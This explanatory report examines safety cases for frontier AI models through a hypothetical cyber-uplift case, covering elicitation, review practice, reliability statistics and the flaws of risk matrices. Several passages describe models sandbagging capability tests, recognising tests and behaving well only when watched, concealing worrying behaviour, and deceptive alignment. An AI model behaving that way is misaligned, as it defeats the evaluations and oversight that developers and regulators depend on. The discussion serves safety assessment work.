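An obvious defeater concerns elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. Suppose an outside team gives the small model better software tools, trains it further on solved challenges, and gets it to find 14 flaws out of 40. That is above the company's threshold of 12, so the company's claim is false as written, although the margin was wide enough that the model still falls short of the apprentices' 18. If the company proposes raising the threshold to 16, a reviewer should refuse unless it has new evidence about apprentices. To answer the defeater properly, the company has to repeat its own tests with the outside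 team's methods and keep improving prompts, tools and training until further effort yields little. It should also let an independent reviewer read the records of individual runs. Goemans and colleagues accept less elicitation effort where the attacker is unsophisticated, which seems reasonable until a skilled programmer publishes a tool that unskilled attackers can download.

A different critic might point out that many intruders don't look for software flaws but instead send a hospital clerk a convincing email asking for a password. None of the 80 challenges tests this, although Goemans and colleagues list such targeted emails (spear phishing) among the methods a developer should consider. The company must either test the model's help with them or narrow its top claim to software flaws, which would leave this risk to the hospital outside the claim. Some attack methods are also secret for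 national security reasons, so the company may need help from government specialists to complete its list. Even a critic who could not name a missing method could reject the case if the company gave no good reason to believe that its selection of risk models was adequate.

The company's definition of uplift also leaves out the number of attacks a person can carry out. A model might leave the data analyst no more skilled but let her attack 500 hospitals in the time she would have needed for five. Her success rate per hospital could stay the same while the expected number of intrusions rose a hundredfold. The scores in the table would not show this increase, and a wider safety margin would not help. The company would need a separate claim about the number of attacks, supported by measurements of how much time the model saves. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not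 yet cover attacks that become larger or more frequent.

The company also chose the challenges, and because it wants to release the model, it might have favoured tasks that the model does badly on, perhaps unintentionally. Outside experts would have to check the selection, ideally before anyone saw the scores. The volunteers may also try less hard than a real attacker with a grudge against a hospital. Longer trials and larger rewards would help, but Goemans and colleagues expect such experiments to remain imperfect copies of real attacks.

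The model could also spoil the test by sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered frontier models very unlikely to be capable of this, but any developer writing a case now would have to check again. Their main safeguard is to train the model further on successful solutions, which should make it hard for the model to hide an ability. They acknowledge that this can fail, for instance if the example solutions suit the model poorly. The company could also check whether its models' scores rise steadily with size, because a sudden dip could be a sign of sandbagging.

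More testing can answer most of these defeaters, but showing that the case is complete is harder. In the template, Goemans and colleagues assume that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's abilities. They say that perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases is uncertainty over whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models or used enough kinds of test. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could attach probabilities.

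### Review, rejection and revision

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it to approve or refuse a release. Reviewers have to judge whether the sub-claims would establish the top claim and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. They should also repeat some of the tests. In industries such as nuclear power, one regulator both reviews the case and decides whether to grant a licence, which it can do only after approving the case.

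The Ministry of Defence distinguishes three meanings of a signature. A person who "agrees" a report confirms that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. A person who "endorses" it asserts that it meets the relevant policy and good practice, and a person who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. At an AI company, the engineers might agree the report, an outside auditor endorse it and the chief executive authorise it. An official who overrules independent specialist advice must justify the decision in writing, with evidence. If specialists keep raising the same point, more senior people must endorse the justification.

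A British safety case can legitimately conclude that a system is not safe enough, in which case the report must say so plainly and identify the shortfalls. That conclusion does not automatically bar the system from use, because the decision belongs to the duty holder, the person responsible for operating it. If a particular risk remains unacceptable after every practicable reduction, it is referred to officials of two-star rank, who may still accept it in writing, for example because of overriding military necessity. The defence safety regulator can intervene, with sanctions that range from a corrective action report to withdrawing approval to operate the equipment.

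A failed safety case, like a High rating on the American matrix, may only move the decision to someone more senior. But if that person goes ahead, they are overriding a written finding that the system is not safe enough. After an accident, that decision is harder to explain than a decision to accept a risk rating.

Acceptance is also provisional. ASEMS tells projects to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If new evidence undermines an accepted argument, officials should question the whole case and may have to take the system out of service. Other reasons to revise the case include a new use for the system, a change in its environment, and information from accidents or inspections.

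For AI, Buhl and colleagues suggest building the expiry conditions into the case. Their sketch includes one buffer for a year's expected gains from better prompting and tools, and another for further training. Once the model improves by more than these buffers allow, the developer has to write a new case. If the outside team got its 14 out of 40 eight months after release, the company would have used up its buffer early and would need a new case. A company that had published the model for anyone to download could rewrite its case but could not recall the copies, so Goemans and colleagues would expect it to look further ahead before release.

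Safety cases take a lot of work to check. Buhl and colleagues point out that fixed rules are usually public and short, and that regulators can enforce them more consistently. Safety cases, they say, may be long, technical and partly secret, and they rely on judgement, which gives reviewers more room to favour the industry. They still prefer safety cases for the riskiest frontier models, because the technology changes too fast for good rules and developers know more about it than regulators do. They would add specific rules where the risks are better understood. However, a regulator without the expertise to write good rules may also be unable to find the flaws in a developer's argument.

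### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that AI researchers tend to wait until a model is finished to ask whether it is safe to release, and then answer by testing it. In aviation, they argue, an engine is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the argument. A developer that tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and then writes a justification has left out most of a safety case.

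They also find too little hazard analysis. Safety engineers normally identify the hazards first, then assess and reduce the risks, and build the argument from the results. Clymer and colleagues instead start by restricting their subject to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. In the hospital example, a single patient's death makes the intrusion Catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, but it would fall outside a safety case limited to catastrophes on that scale.

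The critique that this literature focuses on deployment seems right overall but too harsh on some papers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues do focus on deployment decisions, though they note that others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Goemans and colleagues do the same, and mention established hazard analysis methods only as possible support for a wider case. Buhl and colleagues, however, describe the safety case as a living document. They want the developer to sketch the argument during development, use it to find gaps in the design, and track after release whether safeguards work as well as the developer claimed. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but call it brief, and the rest of Buhl and colleagues' paper does deal mostly with deployment.

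One of their objections concerns a serious weakness in the cyber template. The claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks has evidence beneath it but no argument connecting the two, and no good argument is available. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for novel attacks, revise the case and shut the model down. Such plans might limit the damage from a novel attack, but they do not show that the risk was acceptable at release. Goemans and colleagues themselves list the defeaters: harm could arrive before the monitors detect it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

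Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that the reason for using safety cases collapses if AI developers do not adopt the methods that made them useful elsewhere. That would be true if their record in other industries were the only reason, and it is a fair warning to any developer that wants to borrow aviation's reputation. But Buhl and colleagues also argue that an explicit argument exposes gaps in reasoning and puts the burden on the developer, which could hold for AI even if no aircraft had ever had a safety case. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. (Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, is among those who criticise them in the older industries too.)

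The comparison with aviation is also limited because aerospace engineers understand fairly well which design decisions prevent which failures. Buhl and colleagues note that AI developers lack a comparable understanding of how their models work, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on tests of the finished model than one for an engine would. An AI company could document every training decision and still not know which of them made the model safe.

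Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that goal they place two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they base the argument on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In a separate example on weapons, they start from the premise that developers cannot completely remove dangerous information from the training data. They then add training from human feedback and a further technique to reduce the harmful answers that remain. Finally, the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk.

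This covers much more of the model's life than the cyber template does. But the evidence in the GSN sketch comes from published research on the techniques, so the sketch lacks the test results that would show whether the controls are sufficient for a particular model. Feakins and colleagues present it as a basic illustration. They also suggest that the ALARP principle could help when the possible harm is existential and its severity therefore seems infinite. It is hard to see how, because the principle's cost test applies only to tolerable risks, and somebody would first have to decide whether any chance of human extinction is tolerable.

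A developer could combine the two approaches. The company's case for its small model would then also cover what it did before the tests: whether it removed working attack code from the training data, why it gave the model the ability to run commands, and who could use the model inside the company during the months before release. A case limited to the release would not cover an intrusion during those months, and the company would not learn that its next model had crossed the threshold until after training it.

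### Advocacy or evidence

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt made a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a piece from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about what AI companies should disclose. He expects that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, because their task becomes arguing that the model is safe. He thinks this would be worse at a company that would very likely carry on even if it could not make a good case, and that wants the document to make it look as good as possible. He also doubts that companies will write serious cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most.

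He proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report compiles the important evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and areas where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. It does not have to include a conclusion about the level of risk. Independent experts would review the report and comment publicly on anything the company removed before publication.

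Redwood Research's post includes the main counterargument, which concerns the burden of proof. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, a risk report may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to proceed, whereas a failed safety case means the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but answers that in practice they will produce bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws will not be enough to make anyone act.

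Greenblatt's reply is a prediction about politics, and whether it holds depends on who reads the case. A commenter under *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* observed that the situation looks quite different if somebody evaluates the safety case and can restrict a company whose case is doubtful. Without such a regulator, Greenblatt's worry seems justified, and whether engineers follow the British rules and try to refute their own case would depend on their goodwill, though their employer wants to release the product.

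Greenblatt and his critics disagree less than the title of his post suggests. Feakins and colleagues read him as saying that safety cases are not useful, but he would let developers include one in the risk report, where others could criticise it. They reply that a proper safety case already consists of evidence about risk that engineers have gathered throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what the field calls "paper safety". This is a good answer about how people should write safety cases, but a weaker one to his prediction about how companies will write them.

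Feakins and colleagues are also sceptical of a proposal similar to his, in which Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", setting out reasons to think the system dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and others have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Despite that history, a document arguing the opposite side might still help a reviewer of AI models.

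There is a little testimony about how writing a safety case affects its writers. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of the AI developer Anthropic described his team's case for a real model, which followed more than two years of work on the subject, including exercises with hypothetical models. He said that having to establish what security and evidence they actually had changed the team's focus "quite dramatically", and he thought usefully. This is some evidence that writing a case is more than advocacy, but it is one author's opinion of his own team's work, and the team had concluded that the risk was low.

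## What can be claimed about rare harms without failure data

In the hospital example, none of the 40 volunteers broke into the practice network after the company added its safeguards, and the analyst judged that the safeguards prevent 99 in 100 catastrophic intrusions. But if each volunteer still had a 7% chance of getting in, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that all 40 failed. Since 30% of the volunteers got in before the company added the safeguards, the trial result is compatible with safeguards that stop only about three-quarters of break-ins. The difference between three-quarters and 99 in 100 rests on the analyst's judgement, and this difference is much larger for rarer harms.

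### Testing without failures

If each trial independently has probability p of causing the harm, the chance of getting through n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no harm in n representative trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the probability of harm per trial is below about 3/n. To claim a probability below one in a million, the example number for Improbable in MIL-STD-882E, the tester needs about three million trials without harm.

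Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar limit for software that runs continuously. An observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for some time without failing should expect an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer who wanted even odds of a billion further hours without failure would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

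That requirement is less strict than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems.

An observer can draw a strong conclusion from a short test only by starting with a strong belief. In one example, someone tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours. He more or less has to believe this before he starts, and the test adds very little. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer who knows nothing else about it should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last eight models all turned out safe, the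 chance that the ninth is safe would be 90%, assuming it resembles the other eight.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long direct testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years.

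Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier failure-free hours are weak evidence that the repaired program is reliable. This is presumably a bigger problem for AI models, since retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others.

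AI developers do have one advantage in that they can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month in service, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. They thought few safety-critical systems would allow such fast testing, but a language model does, because a company can run three million simulated conversations on many computers at once.

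The 2011 retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini) noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results were trustworthy. Nobody will read three million conversations, so the company would need a program to grade them. A grader that missed half of the harmful answers at random would only double the bound on the failure rate, but if it missed every harmful answer of a certain kind, the test would put no bound on the rate of that kind.

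The trials also have to include the harm, or something close to it. The company can tell from a conversation that a model gave an attacker useful code, but not how often that code shuts down a hospital. It had 40 volunteers and would need three million attackers to measure this directly.

### When a test differs from real use

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testers must choose inputs statistically representative of those the program will receive, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Meeting this condition is much harder for an AI model than it was for flight software.

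Attackers choose their inputs. A random sample of a million ordinary conversations may contain no request that gets past the safeguards, while a determined user might find one in an afternoon and post it online. The rate of harm then depends on how hard people search and how quickly they share what they find, which random sampling doesn't measure.

The model may also recognise when it is being tested. A lift door behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so the inspector can treat his visits as a fair sample. A model that can distinguish a practice network from a hospital's network may behave differently on each, and the company would then be sampling only its behaviour under test. Suppose the company runs three million tests without seeing a failure, but the model recognises 90% of them and always behaves well on those. Only the other 300,000 tests are evidence of how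 it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the company learns nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. The company usually won't know what percentage the model recognises, so it can't correct for it.

A model that can't distinguish tests from use, or has no tendency to act on the difference, won't behave well in tests merely because it is being tested. However, Collman, Rogero and Brewer report in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) piece, that researchers who detected a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found evidence that the model tried to conceal it. They conclude that testers may have only a narrow window in which to detect a given capability, or none. The possibility of no window is speculative, but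 a developer that relies on millions of clean tests needs a separate argument that the model did not treat them as tests.

### Reversals in the risk matrix

An analyst can fill in a risk matrix without failure data, which is part of its appeal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people recommend matrices especially when they have little or no data.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied the mathematics of risk matrices, which he says were popularized by standards including an earlier revision of MIL-STD-882. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Different users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret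 the categories.

The example numbers in MIL-STD-882E produce a clear reversal:

| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the mishap happens | $10 million | $9 million |
| Severity category | Catastrophic | Critical |
| Probability | 2 in a million | 9 in 10,000 |
| Probability level | Remote | Remote |
| Rating | Serious | Medium |
| Expected loss | $20 | $8,100 |

The second hazard has an expected loss about 400 times larger but gets the lower rating, so a program manager can accept it, while only a more senior official can accept the first. This happens because the Remote level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, and all probabilities in that range count the same in the matrix.

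A society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one huge one, which is a good reason to give severity more weight in general than expected loss gives it. But this does not justify the matrix here, because the two losses differ by only 10%.

The ratings can also mislead people about how much a safeguard helps. A safeguard that reduced the probability of a Catastrophic mishap from 9 in 10,000 to 2 in a million would leave the rating at Serious, while one that reduced it from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million would lower the rating to Medium. A manager who wanted better ratings would buy the second safeguard, even though it barely reduces the risk. Cox concludes that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using the categories alone.

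His most damaging result concerns hazards whose severity and frequency are negatively correlated, so that worse outcomes are rarer. He found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for these hazards. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his proofs, says this means that ranking the risks at random would give better results. If every hazard in a log resembled one of the two in the table, the matrix would get every comparison between the two types wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right on average. Frontier AI seems likely to have this pattern, with frequent minor harms and very rare disasters.

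The top severity category has no upper limit, so a 9-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion gets the same Serious rating as the first hazard in the table, even though its expected loss is 450,000 times larger.

Cox advises using risk matrices with caution, not abolishing them, and a regulator could fix some of their flaws with narrower bands and more severity categories. But an analyst with the numbers to place a hazard in a narrow band could compare expected losses instead. Without those numbers, she is more likely to choose the wrong band when the bands are narrower. Researchers have separately run experiments on how people actually use matrices.

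### Confidence in a chain of claims

A safety case usually depends on many claims being true together. Suppose the case for the company's small model needs ten claims, for example that the list of attackers is adequate, that the challenges resemble real attacks, and that the model did not hold back. A reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, her confidence that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in the whole set, she would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim.

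The claims are rarely independent, and their dependence can raise or lower confidence in the whole set. The reviewer can be 95% confident in the set if a single mistake would make all ten claims false, but only 50% confident if no two claims would fail in the same circumstances. An author who reports only that every claim is "well supported" leaves the reader to guess where in this range the case lies.

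Splitting a claim into more parts does not by itself make a case weaker. A single sentence such as "our tests were adequate" may contain all ten of the claims above, and writing them out only makes the existing doubt visible. Reviewers should be wary of preferring a case because it is short.

Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, often with probability networks or related mathematics. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested such proposals, 12 of them according to the SRI computer scientist Rushby (2017). They produced counterexamples, arguments for which a method gives a result that a sensible reader would reject. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give working safety engineers trustworthy results.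 Proponents had usually offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, without running controlled experiments or checking their methods against historical cases.

This is a good reason not to let a company release a model because software calculated 97% confidence in its safety case. It is a weaker objection to the simple multiplication above, which a reviewer can use to see how quickly small doubts add up without trusting the final figure. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini still favour stating uncertainty as probability, partly because it can reveal that engineers have limited grounds for confidence before a system goes into use. They report that some practitioners they respect reject this because nobody can measure the probability of design faults and demanding a number tempts people to delude themselves. The disagreement is partly about who will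 read the probability, since it is useful to someone who will ask where it came from but dangerous if the reader will only check whether it clears a threshold.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Doubt about an argument matters most when its conclusion is a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure is valid only if the report's reasoning is sound, and the reader wants the chance of the catastrophe, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

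P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

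The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest dose errors in 1% to 2% of administrations, even though staff know that a mistake could kill a patient.

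"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk argument into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular situation, and an error in the calculations. In the company's safety case, the theory might be that skill at practice challenges predicts skill at real attacks. The model would include the attackers and methods the company chose to consider, and the calculations would include the code that scores the challenges. Reviewers can check the scoring code thoroughly, but the theory is much harder to check.

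The formula makes it hard to meet thresholds as low as the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a yearly chance of one in ten million for a mass-casualty event. Suppose a developer's ten-claim argument puts the risk exactly at that limit, and a reviewer has 60% confidence in the argument. If the event would have a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance when the argument is wrong, the total yearly risk is about 4 in 10,000, or 4,000 times the limit. Just to keep the risk from flaws in the argument to one in ten million, the reviewer would need to be about 99.999% sure of each of the ten claims, which no reviewer of a frontier AI model could honestly claim to be.

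This example depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which was a guess. Critics could reasonably say that for a small model the event would remain extremely unlikely even if the safety case were full of mistakes, because the model has few relevant skills and the attack is difficult for other reasons. If so, the developer should include those reasons in its safety case. For a model that performs like an expert, the chance of disaster if the argument fails is harder to dismiss.

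Ord and colleagues answer two general objections. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. This is true of moderate probabilities, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. The other is that no argument is certain, so the situation is hopeless. They reply that adding an independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred.

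Independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Having several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two arguments about an AI model could likewise fail together if both relied on the same tests.

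### Level of rigour

Other industries have their own versions of MIL-STD-882E's level of rigour, which requires more work on more dangerous software. In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at its most critical level and 26 at Level D, according to Rushby. He points out that if meeting the top level's objectives makes a convincing case, meeting only a lower level's must make a less convincing one, and that someone should know how much less convincing it is.

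Nobody seems to know what following recommended safety practices shows about a system's dependability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, had not agreed on this for the practices it recommends. They consider graded practices a reasonable way to achieve good results, but found little hard evidence of how much the practices help. They had earlier caricatured the aviation approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, certifying the software by another, insufficient method. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at the British Civil Aviation Authority who admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

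Completing level-of-rigour tasks does not show how often a system will fail. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better interpretation, that finding and removing bugs provides evidence that a program may have no dangerous faults at all. This could be a sensible hope for a few hundred lines of code that shut down a reactor, but not for frontier models, which Ziosi and colleagues report remain persistently vulnerable to attacks that trick them into harmful answers. A developer that has done all the required work on such a model knows that faults remain but does not know how often they will cause harm.

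### Capability thresholds

Frontier AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which a model would need stronger safeguards or should not go on sale. The inability argument for the company's small model used one. Testing a model against a threshold doesn't require three million trials because it measures skill instead of how often accidents happen. If a model can't solve easy hacking challenges, a few dozen of them may be enough to show that.

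Capability testing assumes that a model which fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini say engineers normally cannot make this kind of assumption about software. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will very probably hold the expected load, so engineers can build in a margin. Software has no comparable scale of stress, since it may handle a million hard inputs and fail on an easy one. Using task difficulty as such a scale for AI models is plausible for broad skills, but the tasks that are hard for humans may not be the ones that are hard for a model.

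Even if the assumption holds, Collman and colleagues emphasise that a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a way to make it do more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave this margin out. They also found that some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop, while others use it to trigger extra protections, so crossing a threshold means different things at different companies.

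A model below every threshold could still be dangerous in a way that no threshold covers. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. Anthropic's policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitment about them, because the company thought persuasion was not yet understood well enough. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding of a risk is no reason to treat it as small. They want companies to estimate their total risk, including risks they haven't identified, even if the estimate is a guess. Such an estimate would have little evidence behind it, but a company that made one would at least have to admit that it was accepting a risk it could not describe.

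### Expert estimates

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of harm directly by breaking the path to harm into steps that experts can judge. Ziosi and colleagues describe one such method, which Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025. Analysts pick representative scenarios and divide each into a sequence of events. They estimate how often each event would happen without AI, use benchmark results to help estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Other work from 2025 adapts methods from the aerospace and nuclear industries, or estimates how far AI lowers an attacker's costs at the hardest steps of an attack.

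The hospital analyst did a crude version of this when she multiplied three guesses to get one catastrophic intrusion a year. Suppose a panel of experts gives ranges instead: 50 to 800 attempts a year, a success rate of 1% to 25%, and a 2% to 50% chance that a successful attempt is catastrophic. Multiplying the lowest figures gives one catastrophe a century, and multiplying the highest gives 100 a year, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth and the errors are independent, a standard calculation gives a range from roughly one catastrophe every 14 years to 14 a year.

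Even this wide range is enough to rate the original hazard. When probability is counted per year, MIL-STD-882E rates a Catastrophic mishap as High at 1 in 1,000 or more, so the hazard is High across the whole range. The estimate is less useful for the residual risk. If the safeguards stop exactly 99 in 100 catastrophic intrusions, one would still succeed about every 1,400 years at the low end of the range and every seven years at the high end, so the rating could be Serious or High. The 99-in-100 figure is also the least certain number in the calculation.

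Expert estimates play the same role as the prior beliefs in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis. They largely determine the answer when there are few observations to correct them. Experts who have all read the same benchmark results may share the same mistake, and their estimates cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. Ziosi and colleagues say the proper use and limits of expert judgement for frontier AI remain underexplored. The estimates are probably most useful for cyberattacks, where the steps are familiar and investigators can check some of the numbers against real incidents.

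They also note that companies' frameworks usually accept risks one at a time. If a company accepted 50 independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm in a given year, the chance of at least one harm that year would be almost 5%.

### ALARP when nobody knows the probability

Under the British ALARP principle, a safeguard is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The principle doesn't set a fixed failure rate, but applying it still depends on how much risk each safeguard removes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that a system's risks are ALARP. He shows that engineers can measure it in at least one realistic case but doubts that they always can. Where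 measurement is possible, a team that merely follows a standard may miss worthwhile reductions in risk.

Suppose a new safeguard costs the AI company $2 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and the company must buy it. If the chance is one in a million, it prevents $5,000, and the cost is grossly disproportionate. Experts could disagree by that much about a harm that has never happened, and ALARP gives the company no way to choose between their estimates. A company that dislikes the expense has a reason to prefer the lower one.

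The company can still use the principle to settle many smaller questions. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year would be worth buying at most of the probabilities in that range. If two safeguards cost the same, the company can choose the more effective one without knowing the overall risk, though it does need to know how well each works. Ziosi and colleagues warn that attackers can undo some techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, so a safeguard that seems worth its price in testing may not stay effective.

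ALARP also leaves open whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described the choices for a system whose safety requirement is too strict for anyone to show that it has been met. The people responsible can deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, decide not to deploy it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for the early part of its life. Setting a less demanding requirement makes how much risk to accept an openly social and political decision. For frontier AI, it would let a government permit limited use of a model while evidence accumulated, but only for harms that a society could survive if they occurred.

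## What experiments show about matrices, arguments and auditors

Cox's objections to risk matrices would hold even if everyone read the matrices correctly. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether people read them correctly. They ran two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

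### Reading a risk matrix

In the first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues randomly assigned 1,426 people to see imaginary flood risks presented in one of four ways. Three groups each saw a different matrix, one with rectangular cells, one with square cells, and one with cells that grew larger towards the high-risk corner. The fourth read a short paragraph. As in Britain's National Risk Register, each step up the likelihood scale meant a fivefold increase. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had a larger drop in likelihood because of a local government's actions.

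People with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18, and people with the text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the matrix with growing cells averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant improvement on the text. All four groups did well on eight simpler questions, such as which risk had the greater impact, so most people could find a risk on the grid. They had trouble judging how much bigger one risk was than another.

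In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, the researchers also changed the labels on the scales. Some people saw the steps numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each step was five times larger than the one before. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the new ones. The improvement remained when the researchers dropped the questions whose answers people could read directly off the new labels. Readers of the text gained too, and one version of the text with the new labels scored about 11, level with the best matrix. The numbers on the scale therefore mattered much more than the grid. (Britain's 2020 National Risk Register used the growing cells, according to Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet *Which risk should I fix?*.)

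The codes in MIL-STD-882E are probably even less helpful than the numbers 1 to 5. In a code such as 1D, the D doesn't show how wide the Remote level is. Printing the probability range beside each code would take almost no effort and would help an official read the analyst's judgement correctly, but that judgement could still be a guess. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that numerical labels could make an imprecise assessment look more precise than it is.

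Participants were randomly assigned to formats, so the scores are good evidence about the formats, but weaker evidence about the officials who sign for weapons or the executives who would sign for AI models. Most participants had no experience of risk matrices, and those with experience were comparatively good at using the standard one. Each matrix also showed only one or two risks, so the experiments may understate how much a matrix helps someone comparing fifty hazards. Participants also only read risks that someone else had already placed. For frontier AI, the hardest step comes earlier, when an analyst with no failure data has to decide which cell a hazard belongs in.

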